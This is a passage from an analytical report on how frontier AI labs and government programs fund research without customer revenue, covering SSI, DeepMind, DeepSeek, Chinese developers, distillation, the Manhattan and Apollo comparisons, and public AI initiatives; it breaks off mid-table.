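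Sutskever also argued that new ideas need less compute than the best finished systems. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that set off the modern boom in neural networks, was trained on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64. Patel pointed out that the transformer became so important only after people tested it at larger and larger scales. A laboratory with 50 promising ideas may need a lot of compute to find out which ones keep working as they are scaled up. Sutskever thought SSI had enough compute to convince itself that its ideas were right, but agreed that more helps in building the best system.

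On 27 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a supply of its newest chips that would increase SSI's compute tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. Nvidia didn't disclose the sum, but *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* puts it at roughly $5 billion, citing Reuters and Bloomberg.

By 25 November 2026 SSI had about 50 employees and had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). It had raised about $8 billion, less than OpenAI spent on research in the first quarter of 2026. Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, had said a model would come out in August, but none did. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything before the end of the year at 3 percent, and expects it to have a frontier-class model around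 June 2030.

Nobody outside SSI can measure how far it is from the best models. Nvidia says it invested after seeing some of the company's research, which is mild evidence that the work is promising, though Nvidia also gains a buyer for its chips. A famous researcher was able to raise billions of dollars for SSI without a product, but after more than two years the company has not yet shown that the money leads to faster progress.

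SSI still faces some commercial pressure despite having no customers. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Sutskever had already become less sure about waiting. In the 2025 interview, he said SSI might release something earlier because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because people may need to see powerful AI in use to understand it.

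### Two newer startups

Other researchers have left large developers and raised similar sums. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in July 2025 before releasing a product. It then launched Tinker, a service for adapting existing open models, and in March 2026 it secured a large supply of Nvidia's chips. By then it had not said when it would release its expected frontier models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026).

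Reflection, which plans to publish its models openly, raised $2 billion in October 2025, also before it had a frontier model. *Nvidia Backs Reflection in $150M/Month SpaceXAI Deal and Unveils Robotics Safety System* reports that Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month for chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center from July 2026 through 2029, after an initial period of lower payments. Nvidia's $800 million investment in the company would cover a little over five months at that rate. The whole contract would cost roughly $6 billion, so Reflection will need customers or much more outside funding well before it ends.

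### DeepMind inside Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and covered its losses for years. Almost all the revenue in DeepMind's accounts came from other companies in Google's group, which paid it for research and for help with their products.

DeepMind achieved some of the best results in the field with two projects that did not depend on paying customers. In March 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. In late 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any rival in an international competition.

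DeepMind also contributed to the language models that companies sell today. In March 2022 it described Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). DeepMind trained it with about the same amount of computation as its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but on over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than both Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3 across a wide range of tests. Other developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, and they changed their methods.

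That change and the move to the transformer account for most of the past decade's efficiency gains in large pretraining runs. Researchers in another part of Google developed the transformer while working on translation. Both ideas therefore came from a company that did not yet sell access to language models, although it had billions of users of its other products and its advertising paid for both teams.

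Google was slower to turn the ideas into a leading model, though not for lack of money. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Google announced Gemini, its answer, in May but did not release the first version until December. By then it had merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and started selling chatbots and model access in earnest. DeepMind may have lacked a reason to spend heavily on one large language model until a competitor had shown that people would pay for it. But it was also pursuing games, biology and robotics, and may simply have made a different bet about where progress would come from.

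### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a laboratory with almost no sales coming close to the frontier in language models. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang also ran (China Money Network, *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue Despite Growing User Base*, 2026). High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022, so DeepSeek began with hardware that most startups could not afford. The total that High-Flyer spent on DeepSeek is not public.

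In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, about four months after OpenAI previewed its own first reasoning model, o1. R1 scored close to o1 on math and programming tests. It became famous for the company's claim, repeated by Fortune (2026), that training cost only $6 million. That figure comes from DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.8 million chip-hours of V3's final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. This excludes salaries and all earlier experiments. If the final run took about a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the research compute would have cost nearer $60 million, and owning idle or older chips would have added to that. The total would still have been a small fraction of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

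DeepSeek saved much of the computation through the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it sends the token to a few specialised parts of the network. A common approximation for the computation in pretraining is

*operations* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters in use for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. With 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵, over 11 times as many, for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. V3 matched or beat that model on most standard tests.

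DeepSeek has since become more like other companies. Epoch AI estimated its annualized revenue at about $1 billion in September 2026, while the research firm Rhodium Group estimated $500 million. DeepSeek is about to appoint its first chief financial officer and is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. It uses more than 70 percent of its compute for training, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. Anthropic, which has far more revenue, seems to have kept a similar share for research in the first half of 2026, so having few paying customers has not given DeepSeek a much larger share for research.

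### Six Chinese developers and a tenth of the revenue

Other Chinese developers have kept fairly close to the frontier with modest sales. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that six leading Chinese companies together earned about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. At the time, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's about $40 billion. The table gives the report's figures as 张 summarises them, with each company's main source of money besides AI revenue.

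| Company | Annualized AI revenue ($bn) | Main other source of money |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | Advertising on its video apps |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Z.ai | 1.8 | Share listing in Hong Kong |
| Moonshot AI | 1.0 | Private investors |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | High-Flyer, then outside investors |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | Share listing in Hong Kong |

These are estimates and company statements, not audited accounts. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access, so they leave out AI's contribution to the companies' other businesses.

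The technical gap is much smaller than the gap in revenue. Epoch AI compared models' hacking abilities in October 2026 and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best model whose weights (trained parameter values) anyone could download, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap may be wider or narrower for other skills. Fortune (2026) reported in July that large American companies were quietly adopting Chinese models to cut their AI bills, which suggests the models are good enough for much ordinary work.

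Chinese developers' low revenue also understates how many people use their products. ByteDance's Doubao app has about 380 million monthly users and DeepSeek's has about 130 million, but most pay nothing. According to Semafor, Chinese companies spent years competing for market share and gave away shopping vouchers and even cash to attract users. Their progress is therefore better evidence of what developers can do without much revenue than of what they can do without users.

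Publishing the weights also diverts revenue to other companies, because any cloud company can then serve the model. Z.ai began selling access to GLM 5.3 Flash on the marketplace OpenRouter on 26 August 2026. Within 20 days, 26 competitors were selling the same model, and Z.ai's share of the model's traffic there had fallen from 88 to 22 percent, although total use had grown by 17 percent. DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. The companies that serve the rest see the users' requests, so DeepSeek also loses much of the interaction data.

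Open models may still contribute to a broader data loop. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI, and that this use generates data from the physical world. The loop requires widespread use, but the model's developer need not earn much from that use.

### How they stayed within months of the frontier

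Money from parent companies partly explains how these developers advanced. ByteDance's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $120 billion, some 60 times what its model sales would bring in over six months at their current rate. Alibaba earns money from AI through its cloud business, and its chief executive, Wu Yongming, says open models have increased demand for cloud services. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) cites a Rhodium Group estimate that Chinese companies will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, about a sixth of the $800 billion Rhodium expects for data centers in the United States. The spending has strained the finances of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, whose combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later.

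That can't explain the four startups, Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no parent with a large income of that kind. They raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, but only about 9 billion yuan from private investors in all of 2025. They were already releasing strong models in 2025, so the money raised in 2026 came too late to explain their early success. State-owned funds supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI companies in 2026.

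Efficient engineering seems to have mattered more. According to a Brookings Institution commentary cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, export restrictions and limited finance led Chinese developers to focus on doing more with less computation. DeepSeek-V3 fits that account well. But efficient methods spread quickly, and American developers can use DeepSeek's as easily as Chinese ones, so these methods help a poorer company stay close for a time but don't give it a permanent cost advantage.

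Every Chinese developer also builds on published research, including the transformer, the Chinchilla result and many smaller methods from American and British laboratories. Chinese companies publish their own methods and weights too, so one startup can begin where another left off. Leading American developers now publish less than they did, which may slow progress that relies on published research.

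The most disputed explanation is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A trailing developer sends the stronger model many questions or programming tasks, removes the bad answers, and trains its own model to produce responses similar to the rest. The developer gets examples of good behaviour without paying experts to write them or running the long experiments that produced the stronger model.

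Denain and Wu report that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way, more than it accused either DeepSeek or Moonshot of collecting. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

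How much it contributes is harder to establish. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens of output, the total would be 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. That is too little to replace pretraining, but it could have been very valuable afterwards, when a model learns from far fewer, good examples. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, the output would have cost $325,000, compared with the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

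An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits R1 better. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it, and DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method that others then used successfully. There is weaker evidence of copying by Z.ai, whose GLM-5 often called itself Claude, according to the testing company Andon Labs. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because a model can also learn to do this from AI-written text on the web.

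### Following and leading

Except for parent-company funding and some of the engineering, these explanations all depend on another developer having gone first. A leader has to choose between many plausible methods and pay to test them at scale, while a follower can see which one worked, or at least learn that a working method exists and is worth looking for.

OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests how much a follower could save. A follower that knew everything OpenAI had discovered could have skipped the $4.5 billion of research compute that did not go to final training runs. If it also waited a year and the compute needed for the same capability fell sixfold, its final runs would have cost about $83 million instead of $500 million, or about a sixtieth of OpenAI's total spending on research compute. Real followers don't learn everything and must run some of their own experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai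 spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over roughly comparable 12-month periods, about 3 and 4 percent of OpenAI's total.

If followers skip experiments, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. Denain and Wu tested this prediction with the two companies' accounts. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, which fits the prediction, although most of the difference came from its video models. Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies and has wide margins of error. A follower may also need many experiments to reproduce a method that a competitor has kept secret.

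A company that stays a fixed time behind the leader can look as fast as the leader. If the best models gain 14 points a year on a capability index, a company that stays six months behind also gains 14 points a year, on a much smaller budget. But if the leader stopped, the follower could keep up that pace for only about six months. It would then have to find the next method itself and pay for the failed attempts.

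Chinese developers' progress therefore doesn't show that the frontier would have moved as fast without customers, because there would have been less to copy if every developer had been as poor as DeepSeek. When MiniMax trains on Claude's answers, it benefits from work that Anthropic's investors and, more recently, its customers have paid for. A startup that copies reasoning training after OpenAI has shown that it works benefits in the same way.

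Other companies also borrow from these developers. DeepSeek's design for V3 gave its competitors cheaper ways to build large models, and Cursor built its Composer 2.5 agent on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A poor developer can discover a method that richer ones lack. But since language models became a large business, no developer on this list has produced the most capable general model of the day without either large sales or a parent company that had them.

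### Who gets the money, and what they want for it

These organisations are few and atypical. Investors gave Sutskever and Murati billions of dollars because of what they had done at OpenAI. DeepSeek is famous because it succeeded, while companies that ran short of money or gave up attract less attention. Inflection AI raised about $1.5 billion, but most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024. In early 2025, Kai-Fu Lee's Chinese startup 01.AI stopped trying to train the largest models. A fair estimate of how often developers succeed without revenue would have to include both companies, and the many others that never raised enough to begin.

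The successes still rule out the strongest version of the flywheel claim, that a developer needs customers to do good research or catch up. DeepMind made discoveries that changed the field, and DeepSeek built a model only months behind the best, before either had much revenue from selling AI.

Most backers still expected these developers to find customers eventually. In August 2026 investors valued Moonshot at about 50 times its annualized revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Valuations that high depend almost entirely on future sales. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself". Globes expects Nvidia to recover its investment in SSI through the company's chip purchases. Liang came closest to being a backer with no commercial plan. He said in 2023 that High-Flyer had gone into AI research more out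 of curiosity than for commercial reasons, but DeepSeek is now preparing to sell shares to the public.

So the startups had no sales but still relied on investors to expect future ones, and they raised much less money without a product. Investors gave SSI about $8 billion in its first two years. In the first half of 2026 alone, investors and lenders supplied Anthropic with $110.8 billion, nearly 14 times as much.

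## Paying for frontier AI from public funds

A government can pay for a laboratory that never earns revenue. The United States has done so twice on a huge scale, for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon. Advocates of a state AI program often cite both. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to fund a program like the Manhattan Project for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can.

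### Two peak years in today's money

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts spending in the peak year of each program at 0.4 percent of US output. For the Manhattan Project, that was about $0.9 billion, using the output figures in Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost?* The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* converts the project's wartime cost of $2 billion to $30 billion to $50 billion today. At the same rate, the peak year would cost roughly $14 billion to $23 billion.

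Apollo cost $3.4 billion in fiscal 1967, its most expensive year, according to Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the whole program at $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. At the same conversion rate, the peak year cost about $40 billion.

| Spending | Yearly amount in recent dollars | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
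| Manhattan Project, peak year | $14–23bn | 0.4% at the time |
| Apollo, peak year | about $40bn | 0.4% at the time |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026, annualized | nearly $40bn | 0.13% |
| OpenAI's compute, planned for 2026 | $50bn | 0.16% |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, forecast for 2026 | $720–740bn | 2.4% |
| AI industry's capital spending worldwide, 2026 | near $1 trillion | about 3% |

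Anthropic alone is therefore spending about as much on compute as Apollo cost at its peak, adjusted for inflation. But the American economy is much larger than it was in the 1960s, and 0.4 percent of it is now about $122 billion. That would cover the compute spending of both Anthropic and OpenAI and leave about $30 billion for staff and other expenses.

Matching the whole industry's spending with public funds would be harder. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest cloud companies made more than $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. That three-month total is more than an Apollo-sized share of the economy would provide in a year and a half.

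A fixed sum also falls behind quickly. At the growth rate Epoch AI finds, Anthropic's compute spending would pass $122 billion about ten months after the third quarter of 2026.

Apollo's budget grew about that fast for a while. It nearly tripled between fiscal 1961 and 1962, more than doubled the next year, and rose another 59 percent in 1964. Then it stayed almost flat for three years. By fiscal 1969, the year of the first landing, it was 27 percent below its peak, and after six landings NASA told Congress that it needed no more money for the program. The Manhattan Project's money dried up just as suddenly after the war. Both programs lost their funding after they had succeeded, when a company would usually get more.

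Urgency made the early growth possible. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the work. NASA's current Moon program, Artemis, has lacked that urgency. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars and projects about $105 billion for Artemis, spread over a longer period.

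The Manhattan Project resembles AI development in how it spent its money. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that 73 percent went on plant and only 4 percent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. AI developers also spend much more on chips and buildings than on researchers, and a government can order chips and buildings from the same suppliers.

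### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what the US government could achieve if it pooled private companies' AI resources and spent on the scale of earlier programs such as Apollo. Their higher budget was $244 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of US GDP. NASA's entire budget was the same share of GDP at the height of Apollo, about twice the share spent on Apollo itself.

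They calculated the largest possible training run from three years of such spending:

*operations* = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244bn × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 2 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶)

The estimate assumes that hardware takes 80 percent of the money and that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year. An H100 chip provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar of its price, and less precise arithmetic doubles that. Running the chips at 40 percent of their top speed for 100 days gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. If spending matched the Apollo program's share of economic output, the total would be half as much.

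Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales in the United States, which gave the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ operations. From the two estimates, they settled on a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, and they would have expected a run of that size about two years later without a national project.

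Electricity did not look like an obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to move its own orders to the front of the queue.

Private spending has since overtaken the estimate. Three years at $244 billion a year is $732 billion, and the four largest cloud companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 alone. OpenAI's forecast for 2027, in the low double digits of gigawatts, exceeds the 7.4 gigawatts that Berg and Ho estimated for the entire project. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If its computing power keeps quadrupling each year, it will have the equivalent of about 27 million at the end of 2027.

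Unlike any company, a government could still put everyone's chips under one organisation. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the five leading American developers together had the equivalent of roughly 6 million H100s at the end of 2025, about three and a half times what OpenAI had. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year, it would take about 11 months to reach that total. Berg and Ho likewise thought that pooling compute alone would bring progress in scale forward by about a year.

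But many of those chips serve customers, so a government that took them would have to replace much of the revenue that now pays for them.

The estimate also assumes ample money and political support, which are the hardest things for a state program to secure. Berg and Ho list other ways the project could fail: a war over Taiwan might prompt it and cut off its chips at the same time, a very large buyer would push up prices, and each big increase in scale requires trial runs that take time. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations might not be the best use of the hardware. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1/2,000 of that amount of compute to train.

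### How public money arrives

American science agencies depend mainly on appropriations, acts of Congress that let them spend a set amount, usually for one year. The Congressional Research Service's *President’s FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* notes that such spending has shrunk as a share of the federal budget, while pensions, health care and other programs that run under permanent law have grown. A $122 billion AI program would take about 7 percent of the roughly $1.8 trillion that Congress now controls through yearly votes.

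Federal agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. A company whose compute spending quadruples each year will be spending eight times as much by then. Congress also often passes the budget late, after a stopgap that holds agencies near the previous year's level. One stopgap covers 1 October to 11 December 2026. Over those ten weeks, a company on Anthropic's trend would raise its compute spending by about 30 percent.

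Congress can loosen these rules. In the 1960s it gave NASA "no-year" money, so the agency could carry over whatever it had not yet committed. Agencies can also sign multi-year contracts, which give suppliers enough certainty to build a factory or a data center. But American law generally forbids officials to promise money that Congress has not provided. Anthropic committed to buy $110 billion of future computing from Amazon. A federal laboratory could do the same only if it had the money in advance, or had special permission and enough set aside to pay the supplier if Congress later cancelled the contract.

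State investment funds don't depend on a yearly budget vote. A government puts in a large sum once, and managers use it to buy shares in companies. They can act in weeks, and returns from good investments replenish the fund. China has used such funds for chips since 2014, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI. However, a fund meant to recover its money needs companies that have customers or might get them, so it is poorly suited to financing a laboratory that will never sell anything.

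Loans and guarantees support the most investment per dollar of public money. Under American budget rules, a guarantee costs only the loss officials expect, not the full value of the loan. If they expect to lose 5 percent on $100 billion of data center loans, Congress has to provide only $5 billion. A government guarantee would serve the same purpose as Broadcom's backing of Anthropic's chip debt, probably at an even lower interest rate. In November 2025 Friar suggested that a federal "backstop" could make OpenAI's borrowing cheaper, then withdrew the remark after an outcry.

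A publicly funded borrower also needs income. If a state laboratory borrowed $100 billion and sold nothing, taxpayers would have to repay all of it, so the expected loss would be 100 percent.

A program without customers is left with appropriations, with or without long contracts. Their one real advantage over private money is that they do not depend on the stock market. When investors cut their commitments to OpenAI in October 2026, a laboratory with a three-year appropriation would have lost nothing. Its risk would come from an election, a budget dispute or a legislature that had lost interest. Even if the laboratory succeeded, the legislature would have to vote to raise its budget, whereas Anthropic's sales grew by 47 percent in a single quarter without a vote.

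### What current programs have bought

The largest American effort, the Genesis Mission, began in November 2025. The White House compared it to the Manhattan Project. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing, model access and tokens.

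The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Anthropic spent that much on compute every four or five days in the third quarter. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that funding limits what it can achieve. He disputed reports that the department was taking money from other research to pay for it.

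Genesis has chosen to use general models that companies make rather than try to build a frontier model. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes 12 projects that share $159 million. One will simulate a fusion device, another will expand a database of RNA structures, and others will design enzymes or run particle accelerators. The mission supported 297 projects in its first year. It may do a lot for science, but because it isn't developing general models, its slow growth is not evidence about how fast a government could develop them.

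On 30 July 2026 the European Union invited companies to bid for public funding for seven "gigafactories", large data centers for AI. The public contribution is €10 billion (Associated Press, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026), including matching money from member states (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). The European Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion of the total was committed at that point (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026).

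*EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026) says each site should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and together they would more than double the capacity of the EU's 19 existing AI data centers. *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Andrei Stan, 2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening them. If each site has only the minimum and each chip does the work of five H100s, all seven would equal 3.5 million H100s. That is about twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and many separate users would share them. The full €30 billion, about $34 billion, is less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a year.

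China has put its largest sums into chipmaking. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The fund is planned to last 15 years, so it averages a little over $3 billion a year. A separate national fund for AI companies began in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. Local governments also invest. In March 2025, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan, or $250 million, into Z.ai, slightly more than the company spent on research compute over a year.

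### Publicly funded models

Among government laboratories, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute came closest to the frontier with Falcon 180B, released in September 2023. It was then probably the strongest model whose weights anyone could download. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, placed it between GPT-3.5 and the six-month-old GPT-4.

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released the language model Apertus in September 2025, a month after GPT-5. They published the weights, the training data and the methods, and trained the model on text in more than 1,000 languages. On general knowledge, it roughly matched a Llama model that Meta had released 14 months earlier, but was weaker at math and programming.

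In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to share computing, data and other support worth about 530 billion won ($380 million), and planned to drop the weakest teams along the way. The aim was to reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The electronics group LG did best in the first round with K-EXAONE, which scored 32 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with about 50 for the best commercial models.

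| Model | Released | A leading commercial model then | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (Abu Dhabi) | September 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | GPT-5 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea) | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last column uses the approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. GPT-4, the best model when Falcon came out, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and Falcon took nearly a fifth as many. By February 2025, xAI was using about 4 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, more than 60 times what the Swiss team used for Apertus. Abu Dhabi's laboratory didn't try to keep up, and the models in its next main series, in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters or fewer.

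India's program is similar in scale. In March 2024 the government approved about $1.25 billion over five years, mostly for subsidised computing, and it later gave the startup Sarvam the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. At $2 per chip-hour, that is worth about $36 million. In February 2026 Sarvam released a 105-billion-parameter model that is particularly strong in Indian languages. It compared the model mainly with open models of similar size.

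### Small budgets and state direction

The obvious explanation for these results is lack of money. Each of these programs had less than a tenth of OpenAI's budget, and a company with so little would also have fallen behind.

DeepSeek-V3 complicates that explanation. Its final training run took about half as many operations as Apertus's, and DeepSeek released it nine months earlier, yet it was much better at math and programming. DeepSeek spent more on earlier experiments and had a team that had already built several models. It also did not have the same restrictions on data. The Swiss developers left out text from websites that had asked AI companies not to use it, even if the request came after the text was collected. They wanted to show that an open model could respect such requests and accepted that this might make it less capable.

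Other governments have chosen aims that compete with capability. South Korea eliminated the internet company Naver from its contest in January 2026, partly because Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. A company such as Cursor can build on a Chinese model whenever that is cheaper. A government that wants independence from foreign suppliers has good reason to forbid this, but its developers must then repeat work that others have already published.

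Governments also tend to divide the money. South Korea started with five teams, the EU wants seven sites, and Genesis has 297 projects. Some of this is sensible, since nobody knows in advance which team will do best. Dividing the money also wins support from more regions and institutions. But if five Korean teams had shared $380 million equally, each would have had $76 million, about half of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. The Manhattan Project and Apollo also had many sites, but each program had a single goal.

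Z.ai took public money in exchange for shares, but it made its own technical decisions and sold its models, which have stayed within months of the best closed models in hacking ability. This fits the view that state direction does more harm than state money. But Z.ai also had private investors and, like other followers, could learn from the leaders.

State-backed research has helped commercial developers less directly. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had government funding, announced Wu Dao 2.0. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, though it used only some of them at a time. It never became a widely used product, but Tang Jie, who led the work, was also a founder of Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who took part, later founded Moonshot.

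No government has yet given one laboratory tens of billions of dollars a year to build the most capable model it can, so the poor results of small programs are weak evidence of how a large one would perform. Those results do suggest that extra money would help less if it came with conditions about languages, suppliers, data and regions.

### The state as a customer

Governments can also speed up a technology's development by buying it. The best-known case is the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed it in 1958 and 1959, but early circuits cost far more than the separate parts they replaced, so ordinary manufacturers had little reason to buy them. Builders of missiles and spacecraft were willing to pay the high price because they needed light, very reliable parts.

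The economist John Tilton compiled the early sales in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971).

| Year | US production ($m) | Share bought for defense and space | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 |

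The Minuteman II missile and Apollo's guidance computer dominated the early market for integrated circuits. As manufacturers made more circuits, they learned to waste fewer of them, and prices fell by 95 percent in six years. Other customers then entered the market, buying about $22 million worth in 1965 and nearly $200 million in 1968. Government purchases rose throughout, from $4 million to about $115 million, while their share of the market fell by almost two-thirds.

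The government mostly left circuit design to the companies, and it did worse when it backed a design of its own choosing. In 1959 the Air Force gave Westinghouse a contract to develop "molecular electronics", which would have built whole circuits into a crystal without separate components. Little came of it, and the Air Force ended up using integrated circuits in its missiles.

AI developers already have the mass market that chipmakers lacked in 1962, so a government can't play the same role for them. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic now takes in that much revenue in a little over a day. Federal agencies also got some AI products almost free that year, whereas the early chip buyers had paid the highest prices in the market. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise.

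To have the same share of the AI market that it still had of the integrated circuit market in 1968, the US government would need to buy 37 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. At their third-quarter sales rates, that would be about $40 billion a year, about 85 times what the Senate draft allows for Genesis. A promise to buy that much for several years would also help the companies borrow, because lenders could count on the income. These purchases would add to the commercial feedback loop, and the companies would still decide what to build with the money.

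## Whether a state program without customers would be faster

If a government could spend as much on frontier AI as a leading company does, the speed of its program would depend on how it organised the work. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) records that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, but the comparison does not specify how a program would be organised. The government could set up a new agency with its own researchers and chips. It could merge existing companies, close their products and direct the combined laboratory. Or it could put money into companies that keep selling their models.

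| Design | Sales | Investors' expectations | Interaction data | In-house use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
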